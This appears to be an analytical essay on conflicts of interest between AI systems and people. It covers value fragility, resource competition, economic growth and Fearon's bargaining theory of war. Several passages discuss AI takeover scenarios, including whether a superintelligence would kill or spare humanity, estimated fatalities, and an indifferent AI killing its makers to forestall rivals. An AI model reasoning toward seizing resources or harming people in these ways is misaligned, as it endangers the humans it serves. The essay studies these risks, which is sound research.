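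An agent that knows the angle between its direction and another agent's, or an upper limit on that angle, can stop before its steps could hurt the other agent. If the resident's direction is at most 53° from the planner's, any step within 37° of the planner's direction cannot hurt the resident. The planner's first stage goes exactly in the planner's direction, but building only roads is about 63° away from it, so the planner would stop with the park complete and the resident at 15.

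Karwowski and colleagues proved that a rule of this kind prevents reversals, and it did so in all their experiments. But the rule is designed for the worst case, so it can stop the planner too early for another resident who is at the same angle from the planner but wants mostly roads. Stopping early reduced the reward by an average of 10% to 44%, depending on the environment.

### Whether value is fragile

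Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that human values are more like the product than the sum in the ten-feature example. His essay *Value is Fragile* claims that a future shaped by goals that do not reliably inherit the details of human morality "will contain almost nothing of worth".

Yudkowsky supports this with thought experiments that each remove one value. A mind with almost all human values except boredom might find the single best experience and replay it forever. A mind that wanted human feelings but didn't care what caused them might feel that it had made a discovery or helped a friend without doing either. A mind that valued everything except conscious experience might make real discoveries with nobody there to enjoy them, although he isn't sure such a mind is possible. He claims that there is more than one value whose omission alone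 would ruin the future, but not that this is true of every value.

The 2007 essay *Fake Utility Functions* explains why an agent's remaining values would not restore a missing one. Human values are numerous and mostly don't derive from one another. A mother, for example, doesn't love her daughter as a means to some other goal. An agent that lacked one of these values would therefore have no reason to invent it. The essay gives the example of a superintelligence that gives people everything they want except control over their own lives.

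Some values may matter much more than others. *In Praise of Boredom* argues that losing any one of sympathy, boredom or consciousness would destroy most of the future's expected value. Yudkowsky adds that if aliens had evolved just these few qualities, people might want to be friends with them. On this view, an agent that shares three important values with us could be safer than one that shares a hundred less important ones.

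One objection is that any capable agent would need something like boredom, because an agent that never tries anything new will miss better options. Yudkowsky replies that a capable agent would explore only while exploring was useful, then repeat the best option it had found.

Katja Grace, another writer on AI risk, doubts that an AI is likely to miss a whole value in this way. Carlsmith, in *An even deeper atheism*, quotes her comparison with human faces. Faces are fragile too, since one without a nose hardly looks like a face, yet systems that learn to generate pictures of faces almost never leave out the nose. An AI that learned human values from examples might similarly make only small errors. The comparison is weaker for an optimiser, which would look for the image that best met its own standard for a face, whereas a picture generator aims for a typical one. If that standard is slightly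 wrong, the highest-scoring image may look nothing like a face.

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) tried to calculate how much an agent must know about someone's values to be safe. In their model, a designer assigns a value to every outcome, and an agent maximises an approximation of those values. They compare this agent with two others. One knows nothing about the world or the designer's wishes and does little harm, like an untrained robot that falls over. The other understands the world but pursues an arbitrary goal, and may rearrange everything to suit it. They call a result catastrophic if its value to the designer falls below a chosen threshold between the values these two agents achieve.

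To stay above the threshold, the approximation must contain at least D/p bits of information about the designer's values. For each outcome, there is an average chance that a capable agent could bring it about if it tried, and p is the highest of these chances. D measures how far the threshold is above the level for an arbitrary goal, which is the average result plus half a standard deviation. If the threshold is 0.5 and that level is 0.001, D is about 4 bits. If p is one in a million, the agent then needs at least 4 million bits. It needs so many because most good outcomes will turn out to be impossible, so it has to know enough others to fall back on.

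Four million bits is half a megabyte, about as much text as a novel, which is very little for a modern AI system to learn. Marklund and colleagues expect the real requirement to be far larger. They suggest that describing a single outcome might take terabytes and that the agent might need millions or billions of alternatives.

Their theorem also assumes that the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other. Human values don't fit this assumption, since someone who objects to one famine will object to the next. Marklund and colleagues therefore extend the theorem to groups of outcomes with equal value. They argue that grouping doesn't help much if a group's outcomes are all about equally hard to reach. But a group as broad as "everyone has enough to eat" would contain very different outcomes, and a capable agent could probably reach at least one. That would make p large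 and the requirement small.

In the same model, imperfectly shared values can help when an agent is less powerful. Marklund and colleagues limit the agent by penalising it for moving away from a harmless starting policy. They prove that however few bits the approximation of the values can use, some approximation combined with some degree of restraint will do better than the starting policy, as long as the harmless policies available are not always equally good. They call this "Goldilocks' Law".

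### Whether the argument also applies between people

Carlsmith, a philosopher, asks why Yudkowsky's argument should apply only to machines. In his rough reconstruction of it, two slightly different utility functions may favour similar outcomes in familiar situations, but a powerful optimiser searches far more widely, and in that larger space the two functions stop being correlated. The outcome the optimiser ranks highest is then no better by the other function than a random one. Carlsmith says this argument is incomplete because it doesn't explain when or why the correlation should break down. Karwowski and colleagues found reversals in only about a fifth of their experiments, though their agents were far less powerful than the optimisers Carlsmith has in mind.

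If the argument works, however, it applies whether or not the two agents are human. Some of Carlsmith's friends would be happy with a future of repeated bliss or of experience machines, which Yudkowsky considers almost worthless. Different moral theories agree that stealing from the poor is wrong, but they recommend very different things when taken to extremes. Classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness as possible, might fill the universe with bliss, while negative utilitarians, who want as little suffering as possible, might prefer to leave it empty. Even classical utilitarians might split into groups with slightly different ideas of perfect pleasure, and each group would see little value in the universes the others would create.

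Further thought would not necessarily make people's values agree, either. If someone holds a false belief about the world, their predictions fail and they have a reason to correct it. Yudkowsky argues that nothing similar corrects an AI's goals, so it could reflect on them at length and end up with almost any goals. Carlsmith replies that people also start out with tangled, partly inconsistent goals. Unless there are moral facts that reflection can discover, slightly different starting points could lead people to different conclusions too.

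Taken to its limit, this reasoning would make everyone a paperclip maker from everyone else's point of view. It would even give people a reason to distrust their future selves, because reading a book or falling in love might change their values. This is the "deeper atheism" of Carlsmith's title, a refusal to trust any values except one's own at this moment. Carlsmith doesn't hold this view, and thinks many people would create a future much better than one full of paperclips. But he argues that anyone who accepts Yudkowsky's premises needs a reason not to take the reasoning that far.

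People might converge on similar values if they reflected for long enough. Carlsmith calls this a convenient hypothesis that nobody has yet defended. Surveys can measure how much people's values overlap now, but not what they would want after long reflection. If we still believe that most people would make tolerable rulers of the universe, we have some reason to doubt that small differences in values, including those between people and AI systems, are as dangerous as the argument implies.

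Carlsmith himself responds by questioning the idea of a single ruler. People have never had identical utility functions, and they live together partly because laws, incentives and the power of others prevent anyone from optimising the whole world. But he doesn't think a balance of power is enough by itself. If the balance is among agents that want staples, thumbtacks and paperclips, people are no better off unless they have some power of their own. It also doesn't help much if those agents have complex values, because there are so many complex sets of values other than human ones that such an agent is still unlikely to want what people want.

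A commenter on the essay objects that if adding agents with different values always made us worse off, population growth would be bad for everyone already alive, because each newcomer has different values and reduces everyone else's share of power. The commenter doubts that people would be better off in a world of 800 million than in one of 8 billion. This is a good reply to the claim that differences in values are always harmful, but it is less convincing against the fear of a single dominant agent, because population growth doesn't put one newcomer in a position to take everything. The commenter also accepts that AI systems could be dangerous if they were warlike or formed a coalition against people.

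### Identical goals that make agents rivals

Carlsmith mentions egoists as another example of conflicting goals. Bob wants good things for Bob, and Sally wants them for Sally. Their goals have the same form, and a computer program can make the resemblance exact.

Suppose two copies of a program have the goal "maximise the energy I control" and 100 units to share. Their code is identical, but it doesn't determine either copy's utility function on its own, because "I" refers to a different copy in each case. If the first copy gets 70 units, that outcome is worth 70 to it and 30 to the second.

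Indexical goals can include some concern for others. Suppose each copy's utility is the square root of its own energy plus half the square root of the other's. Each copy's ideal split would then be 80 units for itself and 20 for the other. If one copy gets its ideal split, the other still reaches 80% of its maximum utility, and an even split gives both about 95%. If neither copy cared about the other, one copy's ideal split would leave the other with nothing, and an even split would give each about 71%.

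People's values are often partly indexical. Two parents who each care most about their own child's education might give identical answers to a questionnaire about their values and still compete for the last place at a school.

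## Goals that need few resources or different ones

The two parents compete because the school has only one place left. If it had two, or if one parent preferred another school, both could get what they want, even if neither cared more about the other's child. The argument about scarce resources fails if any of its first three premises is false: that more resources serve each goal better, that both goals need the same resources and each unit can serve only one of them, and that neither agent values what the other would make.

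### Different inputs

Separable goals remove the second premise, but the conflict returns if the separation is incomplete. Suppose 60 of the 100 units of energy are sunlight, which paperclips need, and 40 are tidal power, which stamps need. If the paperclip maker can also use tidal power at half efficiency, it can make 60 paperclips from the sunlight and another 20 from the stamp maker's 40 units. If it leaves the tidal power alone, it makes a quarter fewer paperclips than it could. New technology often lets people replace one resource with another, so goals that are separable now may not stay that way.

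Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) examines how good the future could be if people with different moral views bargained over it. Some groups might want planets to live on, and others might want to preserve beautiful regions of space. Some might care most about our solar system, while others don't mind where their resources are. Groups can also differ in how soon they want things and how much risk they accept. Most of these differences reduce competition without ending it. A group that doesn't mind where its resources are would still want the solar system, but it would trade it for a slightly larger region elsewhere.

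People with similar values can find it harder to make such deals. In one of MacAskill and Moorhouse's examples, Annie and Bob both care about worship, but of different gods, and Claudia cares mostly about the environment. Annie probably has more to gain from a deal with Claudia than with Bob, because she and Bob want to use the same things for worship, and no act of worship serves both gods.

The second premise also fails if one unit of resources can serve both goals at once. MacAskill and Moorhouse call two views "resource-compatible" if the same resources can almost fully satisfy both. For example, one group might value only bliss and another mainly wisdom. Suppose each unit of energy supports one person, who can be completely blissful, completely wise, or 90% of the way to both. If the groups divide 100 units evenly, each gets 50 people of the kind it wants. If they instead use all 100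 units to support people who are 90% of the way to both, each group gets the equivalent of 90.

### Satiable goals and diminishing returns

A satiable goal removes the first premise, but only for the agent that holds it. If the stamp maker wants only 5 stamps, it has no reason to compete for the other 95 units and loses nothing when the paperclip maker takes them. But the paperclip maker's utility is linear in resources, meaning that each unit adds as much as the last, so it gives up 5% of its maximum by leaving the remaining 5 units. Their interests still conflict, because the paperclip maker gains by taking the units the stamp maker needs.

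Many goals have no exact point at which the agent has enough, but each extra unit adds less utility than the one before. The table shows how much utility an agent loses by giving up part of the 100 units, as a share of what it would get from all of them.

| How utility depends on energy | Loss from giving up 5 units | Loss from giving up 50 units |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 5% | 50% |
| Square root | 2.5% | 29% |
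| Levels off (every 10 units close 63% of the remaining gap to a ceiling) | 0.003% | 0.7% |
| Fully satisfied by 5 units | 0% | 0% |

Diminishing returns weaken the first premise without removing it. In the second and third rows, each agent would still prefer to have all the energy. But if utility levels off as in the third row, an even split gives both agents more than 99% of their maximum, so neither would gain much by fighting for more.

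Yudkowsky doubts that a powerful AI would be so easy to satisfy. In MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, he considers an AI whose training has given it a utility function with a hundred unplanned parts. He expects that at least one part would always benefit from a little more energy. For illustration, if each part independently has a 95% chance of being satiable, the chance that all of them are is about 60% for an agent with ten parts, but less than 1% for an agent with a hundred. In this respect, complex agents are more likely to conflict than simple ones.

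The insatiable part may account for only a small share of an agent's utility. An agent might get 99% of its possible utility from the first 5 of 100 units and still want the other 95 for the last 1%. Its interests conflict with those of anyone else who wants those 95 units, though it would lose little by giving them up.

Yudkowsky also argues that modest goals may not last. A lazy agent might find it easiest to build a hard-working assistant, which would use far more resources than the agent itself would have. If an AI company built a system that wanted only a small solar panel in the woods, the company would consider it a failure and build a more ambitious one. This second argument is about what companies would choose to build, so it doesn't apply to people or existing agents.

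### When one agent makes what the other needs

The third premise fails if one agent's work produces something the other can use. Suppose the stamp maker also produces scrap wire, which the paperclip maker can use even if it doesn't care about stamps. If each unit of energy spent on stamps yields enough wire for 0.3 paperclips, the paperclip maker would still rather have the unit itself, because it could use it to make a whole paperclip. If each unit yields enough wire for 1.2 paperclips, both agents want the stamp maker to have all the energy.

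The benefit may also be limited. If only the stamp maker's first 20 units of energy produce wire, and each unit yields enough for two paperclips, the paperclip maker does best by leaving the stamp maker exactly 20 units. The paperclip maker then gets 40 paperclips from the wire and 80 from its own energy, or 120 instead of 100. The two agents therefore compete only for the remaining 80 units.

People often cite the economist David Ricardo's law of comparative advantage as a reason for the strong to trade with the weak. In Yudkowsky's illustration, Freedonia makes both hot dogs and buns faster than Sylvania, and each country wants 30 hot dogs and 30 buns. Working alone, Freedonia needs 26 hours and Sylvania 50. If Freedonia trades 30 buns for 15 of Sylvania's hot dogs, both save time, with Freedonia needing 25 hours and Sylvania 45.

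The calculation compares trading with leaving each other alone, and omits the possibility that Freedonia could gain still more by taking Sylvania's land. Cars replaced horses when a horse's work was no longer worth the price of its hay, and Yudkowsky sees no reason why people should produce more from a given amount of sunlight than a superintelligence could. Soares (2023), in *But why would the AI kill us?*, adds that a capable enough AI could take its trading partners apart and use the material to build better ones. Being useful to a stronger agent therefore protects a weaker one only while the stronger agent has no more efficient alternative.

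### Drexler's argument from growth

Growth in the total supply can remove the first premise if the goals are satiable, but it removes none of the premises by itself. The agents who wanted 80 paperclips and 40 stamps were 20 units short, so growth from 100 units to 120 would end their conflict. The engineer Eric Drexler argues in *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* that very large growth can also bring rivals' interests closer together when they always want more.

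He assumes logarithmic utility, where every doubling of resources adds the same amount of utility, so going from $100,000 to $200,000 is worth as much as going from $100 million to $200 million. If two actors each start with half the resources and the total grows by a factor of G, an actor that keeps its half gains ln G (the natural logarithm of G). Raising its share from 50% to 90% adds another ln(0.9/0.5), or about 0.59, whatever the value of G.

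When the total grows by only 50%, keeping half is worth 0.41, less than the 0.59 from taking the larger share. Keeping half is worth 6.9 when the total grows a thousandfold and 13.8 when it grows a millionfold. Even an actor left with 10% after thousandfold growth has 200 times what it started with, which is worth 5.3.

Drexler adds that trying to take most of the gains could provoke a conflict that destroys them. Suppose, for example, that such a conflict would leave both actors with what they had at the start. The table shows how high the risk of conflict can be before trying for 90% of the gains is worse than accepting half.

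| Growth in the total | Gain from keeping half (logarithmic) | Extra gain from taking 90% (logarithmic) | Highest risk worth taking (logarithmic) | Highest risk worth taking (linear) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 0.41 | 0.59 | 59% | 71% |
| 1,000 times | 6.9 | 0.59 | 8% | 44% |
| 1,000,000 times | 13.8 | 0.59 | 4% | 44% |

An actor with logarithmic utility should accept half of a millionfold gain if trying for more carries even a 5% risk of losing it. But if nothing the actors do can endanger the growth, the larger share adds 0.59 to utility at every scale, and they have as much reason to compete for it as before. Drexler's argument therefore depends on greed putting the growth at risk.

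Drexler recognises a related difficulty. Most people would care much more about doubling an income of $100,000 than about doubling a fortune of $100 million, although a logarithmic function assigns the same value to both. He concludes that how much people care about a gain depends on how much they already have when they consider it, and that his argument works only if they face the whole expansion as a single decision. If a millionfold expansion came as twenty separate doublings, each would be worth 0.69, only slightly more than the 0.59 from a larger share. At growth of 3.5% a year, which Drexler gives as typical for the world economy, even a thousandfold expansion would take about 200 years. He is considering a much faster, AI-driven expansion that people could foresee and plan for.

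Growth reduces conflict more when agents' utility levels off. Suppose an agent's utility from x units is x/(x + 10), which approaches 1 but never reaches it. If there are 100 units in total, raising the agent's share from 50% to 90% adds 0.067 to its utility. If the total grows a thousandfold, the same change in share adds less than 0.0001, so the agent has almost no reason to compete even if competing is safe.

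### Linear and positional goals

A linear agent has more at stake as resources grow. Taking 90 units instead of 50 gains the paperclip maker 40 paperclips, and after a millionfold expansion the same change in its share gains it 40 million. In the last column of the table, growth gives it some reason for caution because it has more to lose, but it would still accept a 40% risk of losing everything it could gain.

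Goals about relative position can cancel the benefits of growth entirely. If each agent cares only about its share of the total, 50% is worth the same whether the total is 100 units or 100 million. Drexler's argument still partly applies to goals that are only partly positional. Suppose an agent adds the logarithm of its own resources to the logarithm of the ratio between its resources and its rival's. Raising its share from 50% to 90% is then worth 2.8, compared with 0.59 if only the first term counted, but thousandfold growth is still worth 6.9. Drexler points out that large inequalities could continue while everyone became rich, but he accepts that a desire for power over others would remain a problem.

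People have both kinds of preferences, and wealth can change which kind guides their choices. MacAskill and Moorhouse represent such a person with the function U = f(x) + y, where f levels off and y is linear. For example, suppose someone gets 20 ln x points from spending x units of energy on comfort, and one point from each unit they spend on a goal without limit. Until they have spent 20 units on comfort, each additional unit spent there adds more than one point, so someone with 20 units or fewer spends them all on comfort. With 25 units, they spend 80% on comfort. With 1,000, they spend 98% on the other goal. A thousandfold increase in resources could therefore make people who now behave as if they were nearly satiable behave almost like paperclip makers.

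The unlimited goal could be to help others. If spending on others has more slowly diminishing returns than spending on personal comfort, then very rich people should eventually spend nearly everything on others. MacAskill and Moorhouse think this argument has some force, but they note that selfish wishes can be unlimited too. Someone might want to own as many galaxies as possible, or to make thousands of blissful copies of themselves. Present-day billionaires also give away little of what their wealth could earn. Together they have about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5% return, and they give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that income.

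This gives people a reason to reach agreements before they become rich. MacAskill and Moorhouse observe that a bargain made today could give many people most of what they want, because they mostly want things with steeply diminishing returns. If they waited until they were rich, they would already have those things and would be bargaining over what they want without limit.

### Agreeing on values and compromising between them

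Linear agents would have no conflict of interest if they came to want the same outcomes. But MacAskill and Moorhouse think it unlikely that most people with power would eventually recognise what makes a future good and work towards it, even if nothing prevents people from reflecting and acting on their conclusions.

People already widely agree that health, wealth and freedom are good, partly because these are useful for many different purposes. Someone who thinks a good life consists of pleasure and someone who thinks it consists of getting what one wants both recommend curing diseases. With enough technology, however, the first might choose endless undifferentiated bliss, which the second could consider nearly worthless. Social pressure also makes people agree outwardly. The Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890 under pressure from the US government, and most Mormons now disapprove of it.

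MacAskill and Moorhouse compare moral reflection to walking. Two people who start at the same place and walk 10 metres in any direction are still close together, but after 100 miles a small difference in direction will leave them far apart. AI advisers might correct people's factual and reasoning errors, but people could still choose different advisers and different ways to reflect.

If there are objective moral facts, they may seem so alien that people refuse to act on them or prefer not to learn what they are. If there are no such facts, MacAskill and Moorhouse, like Carlsmith, see nothing that would make people with different starting points agree.

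MacAskill and Moorhouse are more hopeful about compromise, particularly when some of the views are easy to satisfy. Suppose most people want a society that is excellent by common-sense standards, and a minority wants as much total wellbeing as possible. If the majority takes the Milky Way and the minority takes every other reachable galaxy, each gets close to the best future it can imagine. The minority would get nearly all the resources, and the majority would lose little because it has little use for them.

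Two groups with linear views have much less to gain from trade. Each wants every resource used in the way that produces the most value by its own standards, and these uses are usually too specific for one arrangement to produce much value by both standards. Each group might then do no better by trading than by using its own share, so how much it achieved would depend on how much it controlled to begin with.

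Threats could undermine even the easy compromises. If Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, Alice can demand resources from Bob by threatening to mistreat animals. Suppose groups spend 1% of all resources on carrying out such threats. This lowers the value of the future by at most two percentage points if bad outcomes count as much as equally large good ones, but it could make the future worse than nothing if they count a hundred times as much. A satiable view can be especially vulnerable, because once its goals are mostly met, there may be no further good to outweigh the harm.

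MacAskill now puts the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at 5% to 10% of what it could be, compared with less than 1% in his earlier book *What We Owe the Future*. That estimate depends on his view that only a few kinds of future are close to the best. He and Moorhouse also recommend giving a small share of resources to views that are easily satisfied, because this would take little from the others.

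### Whether a powerful agent would spare a small share

The same reasoning suggests that a superintelligence could spare humanity while giving up very little. The Earth intercepts only about 0.000000045% of the Sun's light. Yudkowsky calculates that if an AI controlled the Sun, leaving this much to people would be like the businessman Bernard Arnault giving away $77 of his $170 billion. But Arnault doesn't give $77 to everyone who would like it. Yudkowsky's point is that an agent gives up even a tiny share of its resources only if it wants the result. If the AI did care about people, it could support them with little energy, because 800 gigawatts would keep all our bodies running, a small part of the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

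Soares adds that people who had built one superintelligence might build another. An indifferent AI might find it easier to kill them than to defend itself against whatever they built next.

Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, replied in a comment on Soares's post that it matters a great deal how much an AI would gain by killing people, because few minds are likely to be completely indifferent to human survival. He guesses that killing people would increase an AI's resources by only a trillionth to a billionth. Even a very weak preference for or against human survival would outweigh that gain. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and most societies spend much more than that on protecting wildlife, honouring gods and other minor concerns. Christiano expects AI systems' preferences to be similarly messy, and sees no good reason to be confident that these systems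 would not care at all about the people who made them.

Whether slight concern is enough to keep the stamp maker alive depends on the form it takes. Suppose the paperclip maker controls all the energy, gets a point for each paperclip, and could keep the stamp maker alive with 5 units. If it also gets 0.01 points for every unit the stamp maker has, it leaves nothing, because each unit is worth a full point as a paperclip. If it instead gets 10 points for keeping the stamp maker alive, it leaves 5 units. With linear utility, it loses 5 points by leaving those units, whether it controls 100 units or 100 billion. If its utility from paperclips is logarithmic, it loses 0.05 points when it controls 100 units but only 0.00000000005 when it controls 100 billion, so with the larger stock almost any fixed concern for the stamp maker's survival would be enough.

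A reader of Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, by Ryan Greenblatt, gives an example of a linear agent that might spare people. The agent loses one point for each person it kills and gains 1,000 for each star it uses. Killing eight billion people would lose it as many points as giving up eight million stars, so it would give up the solar system to avoid killing them, but not the whole reachable universe. The reader thinks an AI is unlikely to develop this goal. The billionth of the reachable universe that Christiano discusses could contain far more than eight million stars, in which case even this agent would not give it up to spare everyone.

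Yudkowsky and Soares's best reply is that an AI would have to care in the right way, not just a little. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, part of the online material for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that an agent's other preferences distort a weak one. People who want to preserve nature might still remove the mosquitoes that kill children. An AI that wanted to preserve people might likewise alter them to suit its other tastes. Even a wish for "free people getting what they want" could lead it to grant every request, including an eventual one for humanity's destruction, or to count all animals as people and build a paradise for nematode worms.

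An AI that had all our values but gave them little weight might act on them once its other goals were nearly satisfied. But if it had only some of our values, Yudkowsky's argument that value is fragile would still apply.

The more separate preferences an agent has, the more likely it is that at least one is insatiable, as Yudkowsky expects, and that at least one favours people, as Christiano hopes. If each of a hundred preferences independently had a 1% chance of including some concern for people, there would be a 63% chance that at least one did. But nobody knows the real probability, or how often that concern would take a form people would welcome.

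Greenblatt largely agrees with Christiano. In notes he calls low-effort and speculative, he estimates about an 85% chance that an AI that had taken over would have at least a small motivation to keep people alive, and about a 20% chance that a small motivation would not be enough. Including other dangers, he estimates that a takeover would kill about half of all people on average and cause extinction about a quarter of the time. Christiano also thinks a takeover is about as likely as not to kill billions, but he considers complete indifference a less likely cause than fighting between AI systems, violence during the takeover, or preferences that happen to be bad for people.

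Competition can make sparing people a large sacrifice, even for an AI that cares about them. Greenblatt estimates that keeping people alive would probably delay the AIs' industrial expansion by less than a month, which would lose them well under a billionth of their eventual resources in total. But if several AIs are competing for those resources and can't coordinate, one that waits a month might lose most of its share to the others.

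## When a conflict of interest leads to a bargain and when to a fight

AI systems that race each other for resources might all do better by agreeing to slow down, yet fail to agree. Wars are puzzling for a similar reason. Fighting destroys things that both sides want, so both would have been better off accepting the war's outcome without fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) argues that a conflict of interest cannot explain a war by itself. An explanation must also show why the two sides could not find a bargain or could not trust each other to keep it.

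### Why a split usually beats fighting

Suppose the paperclip maker and the stamp maker can fight over their 100 units of energy, and the winner takes everything. The paperclip maker would win with probability 0.8, and each side would lose the equivalent of 10 units by fighting. If utility is proportional to energy, the paperclip maker can expect 0.8 × 100 − 10 = 70 units from a fight, and the stamp maker can expect 0.2 × 100 − 10 = 10. Both therefore prefer any split that gives the paperclip maker between 70 and 90 units to fighting.

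More generally, suppose A wins with probability p, and fighting costs A and B fractions cA and cB of the prize. A prefers a share x to fighting if x is more than p − cA, and B prefers it if x is less than p + cB. Fearon calls the interval between these limits the bargaining range. Unless it is cut off at 0 or 1, its width is the sum of the two costs, however strong either side is.

Fearon measures the costs of fighting relative to the value of winning. These relative costs are high when two agents have little to gain from defeating each other, even if a fight would do little damage.

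Fearon's result assumes that there is a true probability of each side winning, that the prize can be divided, and that neither side likes to gamble. If the agents are averse to risk, they prefer a range of splits to fighting even if fighting wastes no energy. For example, if each agent's utility is the square root of its energy, so that returns diminish, the paperclip maker would accept 64 units instead of an 80% chance of all 100, and the stamp maker would accept 4 instead of a 20% chance. An agent that enjoys risk may prefer to fight, but Fearon compares such a leader to a compulsive gambler and doubts that there have been many.

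Spite narrows the range of splits that both agents prefer to fighting. Suppose each agent loses half a point for every unit the other has. In the first example, the paperclip maker then needs at least 76.7 units to prefer peace, and the stamp maker will let it have at most 83.3.

Bargaining prevents waste but doesn't protect the weaker side. If the paperclip maker would win a fight with probability 0.99, and fighting would waste only 0.5 units per side, any bargain must give the paperclip maker between 98.5 and 99.5 of the 100 units, which leaves the stamp maker with at most 1.5.

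The stamp maker could try to make a fight more damaging to the paperclip maker. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) mention a possible system that would destroy resources useful to AIs if they took over. If something similar raised the paperclip maker's losses from a fight from 0.5 units to 20, the paperclip maker would settle for as little as 79 units. But in Fearon's simplest model, one side makes a demand and the other accepts it or fights. If the paperclip maker makes the demand, it would still ask for just under 99.5 units, and the stamp maker would still accept. The threat of greater losses therefore helps the stamp maker only if it has some say over the terms.

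### When each side knows something the other does not

Agents can fail to see a bargaining range that exists. Suppose the paperclip maker thinks it would win with probability 0.8, and the stamp maker thinks its own chance is 0.5. At least one of them must be wrong, but neither knows which. The paperclip maker will not accept less than 70 units and the stamp maker will not accept less than 40, so together they demand at least 110, which is more than there is to divide.

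Fearon argues that fully rational agents with the same information would reach the same estimate of their chances in a fight. If they disagree, each must know something the other doesn't, such as the quality of its weapons. They could both gain by sharing what they know, so a complete explanation must also include the reason they don't.

They can fight even when they agree on the odds. Suppose both know that the paperclip maker has a 0.8 chance of winning, but only the stamp maker knows whether a fight would cost it 10 units or 2. The stamp maker would accept slightly more than 10 units in the first case and slightly more than 18 in the second. If the paperclip maker can make only one final offer, it can offer about 18 and be certain of keeping about 82. If it offers about 10 instead, it keeps about 90 if the stamp maker accepts and gets 70 on average if they fight. If it thinks the higher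 cost is 70% likely, the lower offer is worth about 84 on average, so it makes that offer and accepts a 30% risk of a fight.

The stamp maker could say that it would lose little by fighting, but it would say so whether or not this was true, so the paperclip maker would learn nothing. A signal is convincing only if an agent that would lose a lot by fighting would not want to send it. States mobilise troops to send such a signal, but mobilising can itself start a war.

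Fearon gives historical examples of both problems. In July 1914, Russian officials told Germany that they would not tolerate an attack on Serbia. German leaders discounted the warnings because Russia had a reason to exaggerate, and the German foreign secretary predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff thought Japan had an even chance if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence but could not explain why it was confident without revealing its plans.

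### When neither side can trust the other to keep a deal

Two agents who know everything relevant about each other may still fight because nobody can enforce an agreement between them. Fearon imagines two gunslingers who would each most like to shoot the other in the back but prefer peace to a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can rely on the other's promise not to shoot.

The advantage of striking first can remove every stable split of the 100 units. Suppose the paperclip maker wins with probability 0.95 if it attacks first and 0.6 if the stamp maker does, and each side loses 10 units in a fight, whoever wins. The paperclip maker could then expect 85 units from attacking first, and the stamp maker could expect 30. No split can give both of them that much, so at least one would be tempted to break any agreement, even though both would prefer an 80–20 split to a fight in which they attack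 at the same moment.

Fearon doubts that the advantage of striking first explains many wars on its own. European leaders in 1914 thought this advantage was great, but they had lived at peace with the same weapons until then. He thinks it more often narrows the range of bargains both sides would accept, which makes the other problems harder to solve.

A shift in power can have a similar effect. Suppose the agents will have 100 units of energy to divide each year for ten years, a single fight would decide who gets all the remaining energy, and each side would lose 50 units by fighting. The paperclip maker has a 20% chance of winning in the first year, but an 80% chance from the second year on. If the stamp maker attacks at once, it can expect 0.8 × 1,000 − 50 = 750 units. If it waits, the paperclip maker can give it all 100 units in the first year, but can later force it to accept as little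 as 0.2 × 900 − 50 = 130 for the other nine years. That would total only 230 units, so the stamp maker is better off attacking.

If the stamp maker got 80 units every year and the paperclip maker got 20, they would end up with 800 and 200, which is better for both than a fight in the first year. But the paperclip maker will have no reason to honour that split once it is stronger. Fearon points out that the declining side may fight now even if it doesn't fear a later attack, because the peace it would have to accept later is bad enough. The rising side can sometimes prevent the war by giving up part of its new strength.

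Powell (2006) puts disputes over things that affect future bargaining power, such as the dispute over the Golan Heights in 1967, in the same class. Energy could affect the future bargaining power of the paperclip maker and the stamp maker, because an agent that gives up 10 units today may have less to defend itself with when the other asks for 10 more.

Commitment problems only partly explain long wars. The Allies demanded Germany's unconditional surrender in the Second World War largely because they did not believe that a deal with Hitler would hold. But Fearon observes in *Fighting rather than Bargaining* that conflicts people blame on a lack of trust often end in negotiated settlements.

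### Prizes that nobody can divide

Suppose the 100 units come from a generator that only one agent can own, and the odds and costs are the same as in the first example. If the paperclip maker gets the generator, the stamp maker gets nothing, so it would rather fight for an expected 10 units. If the stamp maker gets the generator, the paperclip maker would rather fight too.

Fearon accepts that this could cause a war, but he thinks few disputes are like this. One side can pay the other or concede on another issue. The two sides can take turns or draw lots, as Mafia families have done to share out construction contracts. When France and Prussia quarrelled over who should be king of Spain, the candidates could in principle have alternated, although no country would have accepted this.

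If a lottery gives the paperclip maker an 80% chance of the generator, the paperclip maker can expect 80 units and the stamp maker 20, which is 10 more for each than fighting. Powell therefore disagrees with Fearon that the bargaining range is empty when the prize is indivisible. But if the stamp maker loses the draw, it has nothing and can still expect 10 units from a fight, so it has a reason to ignore the result. So an indivisible prize is another case where the agents need a way to bind themselves.

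### What greater transparency and commitment would fix

AI systems might be able to reveal their code or bind themselves to agreements in ways that governments can't. Clifton builds on Fearon's work to ask which causes of conflict this would remove, and adds another cause, miscoordination. Suppose the paperclip maker irrevocably commits itself to fight unless it gets 85 units, and the stamp maker makes the same commitment for 25. Each demand alone is within the bargaining range of the first example, but together they come to 110. Each agent made a reasonable guess about what the other would accept, but neither can back down.

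| Cause of the fight | Effect of being able to prove private information | Effect of being able to make binding commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden strength or willingness to fight | Removes the cause if the agents choose to disclose | Makes disclosure safer |
| First-strike advantages or shifts in power | None by itself | Removes the cause |
| An indivisible prize | None by itself | Lets the agents rely on a lottery |
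| Incompatible commitments | Does not reliably prevent them | Can make them more likely |
| A preference for fighting over any available deal | None | None |

Hidden information may come out simply because an agent can prove it. In the earlier example, a stamp maker whose cost was only 2 units would prove it to get the better offer. If the stamp maker offered no proof, the paperclip maker could conclude that the cost was 10. Either way, the paperclip maker would know what to offer, and there would be no fight.

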